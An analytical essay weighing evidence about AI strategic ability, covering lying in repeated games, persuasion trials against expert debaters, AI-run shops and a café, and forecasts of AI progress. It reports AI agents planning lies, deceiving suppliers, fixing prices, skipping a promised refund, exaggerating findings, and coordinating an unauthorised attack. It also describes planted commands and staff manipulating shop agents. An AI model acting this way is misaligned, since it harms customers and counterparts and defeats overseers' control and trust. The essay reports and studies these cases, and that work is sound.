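*When Agents Lie*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports an experiment in which three leading models played six repeated games over ten rounds. In each round a model wrote down a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted, so a planned lie could be distinguished from a change of mind. In one of the games, El Farol, players decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, so a player who announces he is coming may keep others away. More than 96 per cent of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke in this game already contradicted their private plans. How often models planned to break their word varied with the game and the other players. The experiment is good evidence that the models can plan a lie when lying benefits them. But it doesn't show how often they would lie without being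 given a place to write a private plan and a non-binding announcement to make.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the largest test of bargaining, which *When Agents Lie* does not cover. In this contest, people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times. A language model rated every set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals. Those with dominant instructions got more for themselves from the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. Some entrants tried to trick the other side's model with planted commands, a tactic with no close equivalent between people. Because people wrote the strategies, the contest measures their ideas at least as much as the models' judgement. The agents also did not bargain with human negotiators.

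Left to themselves, models are often bad at closing a deal. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 one-against-one matches on a small map that neither side could fully see. They sent many messages and ceasefire proposals but almost never reached an agreement. About 58 per cent of their illegal moves came from losing track of what was on the map, which suggests that a model can write diplomatic messages while losing track of its own forces. Each model played only about seven matches, too few to show much about which one is best.

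### Persuading people

The strongest evidence of AI ability against people concerns persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk with 76,977 people about 707 political issues to find out what makes a model persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to the person mattered less. Training and prompting worked by getting the models to give more information, but that information was less accurate.

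A year later Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against skilled people. Each volunteer rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of volunteers who had chatted about something harmless.

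| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people who tried did reliably better than the AI's average.

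The debaters lost to the AI mainly on speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and the volunteers could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The AI therefore won by making many claims quickly, and did not need a deep understanding of its listener.

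In a final experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years persuaded people to give 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. The AI persuaded them to give 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. The AI's advantage over trained people counts a little against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. But giving part of a £1 bonus to children in need is a very mild sacrifice, so the prediction still stands for serious cases.

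Most of these effects faded. When the researchers went back to the volunteers in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign that could repeat the conversations might do much better, but nobody has tested that.

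The study comes closer than any other to Hitler's hour alone with Oskar von Hindenburg. Among volunteers who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with people. But these volunteers were paid strangers typing about policy, whereas Oskar knew who was speaking to him, had his father's position to think of, and may have heard threats or promises as well as arguments. The AI would also lose much of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation, because people cannot follow speech at 294 words a second.

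### Where the models fail

Many of the bad results involve long tasks. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for months, finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while one human volunteer ended with about $840. But every model had runs that collapsed. In some, the model misread a delivery date, tried to fill the machine before the goods had arrived, and never recovered. In one run Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

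A conservative of 1932 would have recognised the 2025 agent as a type that is brilliant for a while and then ridiculous, but that judgement would soon have been out of date. About a year later, on a revised version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged around $8,000. Andon Labs reported that it had promised a customer a refund and not paid it, lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, and agreed prices with rival machines. The customers and suppliers were simulated, and its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Even so, between 2025 and 2026 AI agents went from seeming too scatterbrained for business to cheating competently.

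The most quoted negative result comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025. They used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models that write out long reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models did well on small stacks but failed almost completely at around ten discs. Giving them the method in advance hardly helped. Many sceptics took this as proof that the models don't reason.

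Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, published a reply that listed an AI model as co-author. He argued that the models had reached the limit on how much they could write, because the Tower of Hanoi test made them list every move. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models solved the puzzle with 15 discs. He also pointed out that some of the harder versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models down for not solving them. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes. A Spanish group then repeated the experiments. When the river puzzle was solvable, the group's models easily handled more than a hundred pairs of passengers, but they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they worked in stages.

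So the river result was an error by the testers, and the Hanoi result was real but narrower than the paper's title suggests. The models of 2025 lost their place when carrying out a long procedure by hand. This is a serious weakness in an agent on a thousand-step job, and it resembles the lost armies in Ricci's matches. But the method for ten discs is the same as for five, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a model can plan.

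None of these experiments includes a model released since September 2026. The newest persuasion tests ended in May, and the newest tests of nuclear crises date from February. Old failures are therefore weaker evidence about current models than old successes. Later models may succeed where earlier ones failed, as happened with the vending machine. They will rarely lose a skill that an earlier model has shown, although a developer may train them not to use it.

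### The politicians' skills and the nearest tests

Hitler and Mussolini showed several skills that their partners missed or undervalued. Researchers have run fairly similar tests on AI for some of these skills and almost none for others.

| Skill | Nearest AI test | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing partial offers (Hitler in August 1932, Mussolini in October 1922) | Payne's nuclear crises | No model made a concession in 21 games | Whether a model can tell when holding out will bring a better offer |
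| Dealing with rivals separately (Mussolini and the former prime ministers) | Diplomacy: CICERO, and the models that Duffy and colleagues tested | CICERO made incompatible promises to two players; four later models broke 35 to 51 per cent of their promises | Doing this for months to experienced people who might compare notes |
| Timing (Hitler's campaign in Lippe) | The nuclear crises with deadlines, and the prisoner's dilemma with different chances of ending | GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline and none of four without; one small model adapted to the chance of ending and another did not | Picking the right moment when no rule sets a date |
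| Reading an opponent's vanity (Hitler with Papen, Mussolini with Salandra) | The models' forecasts of each other's moves in the nuclear crises | Often close, but wrong at several decisive moments | Finding what a particular powerful person wants to believe, and using it |
| Mass persuasion (both men's speeches) | Hackenburg and colleagues' text conversations | AI beat debaters and canvassers; most of the effect faded within months | Speaking to crowds, and building a following that lasts |

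The test for vanity matches the historical cases least well. Chatbots flatter nearly everybody, because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher in training, and uniform flattery is easy to spot. Mussolini let Salandra expect to lead the next cabinet, and told other men other things. An experimenter could assign volunteers ambitions for an afternoon, but they would not have spent years wanting to be prime minister again, as Salandra had.

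## AI agents at work and the record of forecasts

An AI agent that runs a business has to notice for itself when something needs doing and deal with customers who have plans of their own. In a game or a persuasion trial, by contrast, researchers decide in advance what counts as success and when the test ends. Since 2025 a few companies have let agents try running businesses and have published much of what went wrong.

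### A shop in an office

Early in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, supplied and stocked the goods.

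According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI agent Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes, which staff had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

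Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and newer models could probably fix most of its faults. Anthropic sells models and so had a commercial interest in saying this, but later results partly supported the claim. Its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the same shop run with newer models, which had access to each item's cost and had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. The compulsory checks were among the changes that helped most.

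Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Other plans to control an AI system by having a similar system watch it could fail for the same reason.

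The staff could still manipulate both agents. While the shop was choosing a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted this, confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The AI was closer to Papen's position than anyone else in this story, because it gave away an office on the strength of an assurance. The people running the project had to take the post back. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try a version of the shop, they got the bot to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

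Anthropic suspects that the model made many of the mistakes because it was trained to be helpful and acted like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the shop's results partly reflect that training and are only partial evidence of what the model could do. A later Claude model, given more ruthless instructions, lied to its suppliers in Vending-Bench.

### A store and a café

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines, with total sales of just over $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Within a year of its first machine, the company had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna got $100,000, a bank card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the merchandise, advertised jobs, interviewed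 applicants and hired staff.

Luna was an extremely lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one of the staff said. Another worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy (Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that AI agents often fail to act unless prompted.

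Reports of the store's losses conflict. Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) says that a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months, with revenue of about $20,000 and an AI bill of about $20,000. On etailment's figures, the store had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the AI bill account for $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock, fittings and wages. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some costs from another account, which would make the true loss larger than either report suggests.

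The loss is weak evidence about Luna's ability, though. A shop that takes in $4,000 a month can't pay $7,500 in rent whoever manages it, and Andon Labs' founders signed the lease. Nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Some of Luna's decisions were clearly bad, however, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The Stockholm café, which opened the same month under an agent called Mona, is a clearer case. Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and got a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within a few weeks it had also spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and taken in $5,700. Its purchases included tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs thinks Mona kept forgetting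 earlier orders because they no longer fit in the text the model could consult at once.

Andon Labs later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. But after some pastries went to waste over the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November the only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, and people who came in for lunch walked out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). On most days the café recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as customers spent (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

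### Research without the researchers

AI models get far more training in programming than in running shops, so a shop is unlikely to show their best work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much closer to their strengths. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days per question, $3,000 for its own running costs, more for experiments, and open access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

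The agents did all the engineering without help and came up with hypotheses that closely resembled the original authors', but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

How the agents failed is more relevant to strategic capability than their grades. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of their running budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. A strategist needs to recognise that a plan has failed while there is still time to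 try another, and on this evidence the models of mid-2026 were bad at that.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, defend the view of AI as normal technology, and the result favors that view. But they released the reviews, and the logs and paper for one of the two questions, so others can check much of the study.

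The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the main observation on the other side. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. That same summer, the agent at the café could not keep pastries on a counter. An observer who had seen only one of these events would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

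### What companies say about their own agents

Most figures on how much work agents do without help come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic said in its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. This figure measures something fairly definite, and an outsider has no particular reason to think it false. But writing code is only part of the job, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote all of their own code and still produced two papers that nobody wanted.

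OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. The claim may still be true, but companies usually put their most careful statements in such documents.

Companies also report things that make their products look dangerous. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people intervening at a few decision points. Several security researchers complained that the report gave too little detail for anyone to check. The percentage is at best a rough estimate, since the work in an operation like this is hard to measure. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes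 invented login details, which is easier to believe because it doesn't help the company's reputation.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. The original figures may have been accurate counts of conversations, but they did not measure whether customers got what they needed.

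People can also be sincerely wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A company that surveyed them would have reported in good faith that AI saved time when it had slowed them down. Newer tools probably do save time, but when METR tried to repeat the study, so many programmers refused to work without AI that the comparison became unreliable.

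### Forecasts that were too low

A forecast is a better test of judgement than a memoir, because the forecaster writes it before knowing the outcome. Forecasters have often predicted scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems (2021 forecast for mid-2022) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (2021, for mid-2022) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
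| Recognising actions in videos (2021, for mid-2022) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that somebody has altered to mislead the system (2021, for mid-2022) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 forecast) | 2.3% chance (expert forecasters), 8.6% (subject specialists) | Reached in July 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, difficult programming problems (for 2026) | 14% | 33% |

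Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 forecasts from experienced forecasters, who competed for prize money. The best system at the time scored about 7 per cent on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected 52 per cent by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and models reached that score about three years early. The other forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and people with excellent forecasting records to predict the same events.

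Most of these forecasts were too low, and the largest misses were in mathematics and programming. By the definition at the start, a low forecast counts as underrating only if it was unreasonable on the evidence. The forecasters of 2021 can largely be excused on those grounds. The institute's panel is harder to excuse, because its median expert predicted 14 per cent on the programming test after experts had been making the same mistake for several years. The institute itself has concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

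Some of the gap may have little to do with ability. Developers train for well-known benchmarks, and the benchmark problems sometimes leak into the training text. A forecaster could have judged the models' ability correctly but underestimated how hard companies would work on the test.

### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would be better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, even though regulators had already approved hundreds of AI products for reading scans. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images and that he was wrong about the timing.

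His mistake was mostly about what the job involves. Within a few years, some programs were reading certain kinds of scan as well as specialists. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scan to do, and take legal responsibility for the result. A program that does well on one hospital's images can also do badly on another's.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for the first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 24 months would take about 37, arriving in spring 2028 instead of spring 2027. The team was grading its own work, but the result was unflattering. Two-thirds of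 the predicted pace is still very fast, so the result gives little support to the many critics who dismissed the scenario as fantasy.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in January 2025 that companies like his would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he admitted that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The admission deserves some weight because he was spending enormous sums on AI and had reason to be optimistic. But it may reflect the state of Meta's own agents as much as that of agents in general.

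These errors suggest that people have tended to expect too little of AI on problems with a checkable answer and too much of it in jobs where somebody has to decide what the problem is. The pattern is rough and comes partly from which cases became famous, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily, but Luna, Mona and the rejected research papers also fit it.

### Do these errors concern strategic capability?

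Benchmark scores mostly don't measure how well an AI system handles an opponent. A mathematics problem, for instance, doesn't react to the solver. Like the German election results of November 1932, the scores are precise and easy to compare but provide little evidence of this kind of skill. Someone who expected 14 per cent on a programming test and saw 33 has learned that he underestimated the pace of progress, but very little about whether an AI system can bluff.

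There is an indirect connection, because an agent acts on the world largely by writing and running code. Better programming gives it more ways to reach a goal, including ones its operators didn't think of. The Hugging Face attack required programming skill as well as coordination. An operator whose estimate of a system's programming skill is a year out of date may therefore choose restraints that are too weak to prevent such coordination, even if he judges the system's cunning soundly.

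Few people have published forecasts of strategic capability that can be scored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion conflicted with his. The trials against debaters and canvassers favour Altman's prediction, though only on small matters and for a short time. He had a commercial interest in it, but it seems to have been roughly right.

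Specialists have been surprised too. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and called the attack a major warning shot. It also surprised Kapoor and Narayanan, who are much less worried about AI in general. When people who disagree about so much are surprised in the same direction, that is fairly good evidence that specialists had underestimated agents on this point. But this is only one event, and nobody has kept a comparable list of the alarming things that specialists expected agents to do by 2026 and that didn't happen.

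## Evidence that would correct a wrong judgement in either direction

The Hugging Face attack surprised Kapoor and Narayanan, who gave up one claim about control and kept most of their view. That may be reasonable. How much an event should change someone's view depends on how much more likely the event was if the view is wrong than if it is right. A surprising event that was almost as likely either way should change the view only a little.

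### How much a success or a blunder should count

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI system is a capable strategist, which is odds of 1 to 19. The system then beats experienced negotiators in a trial. He thinks such a win is six times as likely if the system is a capable strategist as if it isn't, so the odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent. A second, independent win that is equally strong evidence raises the odds to 36 to 19, or 65 per cent.

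Then the system makes a ridiculous mistake, such as offering a supplier more than he asked for. If the observer judges the mistake as he would a person's, he might multiply the odds by 0.1, which cuts the chance to 16 per cent. If he allows for the system's uneven ability, as the employer in the bookkeeping example should, and multiplies by 0.8, the chance falls to 60 per cent.

Another observer, who also started at 5 per cent, explains each success away. He treats a success as equally likely from a poor strategist and a good one, so he stays at 5 per cent however many he sees. If he also gives the blunder a likelihood ratio of 0.1, he ends at about half of one per cent after seeing two successes and one blunder. An enthusiast who starts at 95 per cent and blames every failure on bad instructions makes the same mistake in reverse, and stays at 95 per cent.

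The factor of 0.8 needs supporting evidence, because otherwise it is only an excuse for the system. People do seem to make some allowance for the difference between AI and humans, though not enough. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected worse results on problems that people find hard, but the expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual results were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. In their field experiment with the parenting chatbot, 39 per cent of the parents who saw less humanlike mistakes chose to receive a link to it, against 49 per cent of those who saw mistakes a person might have made.

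A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less of this. In it, 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But they did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more.

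The two results may differ because Anthis and colleagues also gave participants a summary with the overall error rate. If so, people overreact to a strange blunder mainly when they have little other information, and a plain count of successes and failures would help. This is a guess, and drawing diagrams is very different from negotiating.

### When it is fair to explain a result away

A success sometimes means very little. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out that many benchmarks let a program score well by exploiting statistical correlations, without learning the skill that the test's name suggests. It also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself. Similarly, a test called a negotiation test may not measure the ability to negotiate.

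A shortcut weakens the evidence by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose capable strategists pass a test 60 per cent of the time and other systems 10 per cent, which gives the factor of six in the example. If the answers have leaked and weak systems now pass half the time, the factor falls to 1.2, and two passes raise the probability that a system is a capable strategist from 5 per cent to only about 7. The two passes also have to be independent. If one trick could have produced both, the second adds almost nothing, and the observer's estimate should stay near the 24 per cent reached after the first.

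A sceptic who suspects that a system passed a test by using a shortcut should be able to say what change to the test would remove the shortcut, and what he would conclude if the system still passed. An enthusiast who blames a failure on the instructions should be able to say how to improve them, and what he would conclude if the system still failed. Devstral-Small did win far more games of Diplomacy with better instructions, but it took extra games to show this. If either of them explains away every new result, no evidence can correct him.

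### What the two sides committed themselves to

The best protection against this habit is to say beforehand what would change one's mind. Some of the best-known disputants about AI have tried.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by the defenders of AI as normal technology and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. This is an honest commitment, but it is of limited use for correcting a wrong judgement, because the evidence would arrive only after strong AGI had been deployed.

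Earlier evidence is hard to find because the two camps expect much the same in the next few years. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on all the benchmarks that the leading companies were then reporting. Both also said they wouldn't be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither high benchmark scores nor a failed booking would do much to settle their argument. Some of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They said they were working on measurements that would distinguish their two predicted futures sooner.

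One of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly work as a tool and wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for several days. But the statement doesn't define "long", so both camps can say they meant more than a few days.

Marcus, an AI sceptic, prefers bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his claims about general AI. After an investor offered to raise the stake, Marcus made a similar challenge in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, betting against its arrival by the end of 2025. Such an offer commits only the person who makes it until somebody accepts.

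Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept one. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film well enough to discuss its plot, and do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
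- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays, and make Nobel-quality discoveries, which count as three tasks
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent confident. The bet is a weak test of confidence, though, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the winner gains only the choice of charity. Marcus also warned readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

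The rules are better than those of most public arguments. A panel that both men accept will judge, and it may take months to do so. It cannot count a system built at enormous cost for a single task. Even so, the men had to amend the task about proofs after a mathematician raised concerns.

The bet will provide little evidence about strategic capability, however, because almost none of the tasks involves an opponent. Marcus would also win even if AI could do every task except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Forecasters could therefore expect him to win and still think very highly of AI. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance, while forecasters on the same site thought it 99 per cent likely that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030.

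### Looking for the question that divides people

In a more systematic effort in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI might cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median estimate of the risk went from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

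Misunderstanding probably does not explain why these participants hardly changed their views, because they could summarise each other's arguments well. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

The question that would have narrowed the gap between the two groups most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The worried group gave this a 25 per cent chance and the sceptics 1 per cent. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The worried group's estimate would be 25 per cent with the finding and about 23 per cent without it. Overall, the participants expected the answer to remove only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap.

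The worried group deserves criticism here, because years without any such finding ought to reassure them more than that. The sceptics had less room to change their estimates, because a person's current estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates he expects to hold later. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent therefore can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 per cent chance that he will later put it at 1 per cent or higher, since a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

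Progress in programming would not have changed the sceptics' estimate of the risk. They thought AI was 70 per cent likely to reach the project's coding standard by 2030, and put the risk at 0.12 per cent whether it did or not. Real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour mattered more, though the two groups might have disagreed about what they had seen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI resisting shutdown, which a worried person might picture as a system defying a government and a sceptic as something harmless that met the wording of the question.

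For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether other top forecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. Relying on that sign is sensible as long as somebody is looking at the information directly. If every sceptic waits for the others, they can all keep their current view, much like the Centre deputies who each waited for colleagues to vote no.

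### Tests that would count most

In adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Nobody seems to have done this for AI's strategic capability. Existing tests each have part of what is needed. Hackenburg's debaters were skilled and had money at stake, but the conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Vending-Bench covers months, but with simulated customers. CICERO played against people, but the games were fast and most of its opponents were amateurs.

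A better test might be a Diplomacy league that lasts several months, with experienced players, a large cash prize, and one seat in each game for the AI. The players could meet between games and compare notes, which would reveal any incompatible promises the AI had made to them. They should also have time to practise against it. Sceptics and enthusiasts would agree on the winning score beforehand, and each camp could write instructions for the AI, so that nobody could blame a loss on the other side's prompt. Independent judges would run the league, because the company that made the AI has too much interest in the result.

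An average player wins one game in seven. Suppose a capable strategist would win three in ten against this opposition, and the two camps agree on a threshold of 12 wins in 40 games. An average player would reach it less than 1 time in 100, and a capable strategist a little more than half the time. The strategist is about 68 times as likely to reach the threshold, so a single league could raise the sceptic's estimate that the player is a capable strategist from 5 per cent to 78 per cent.

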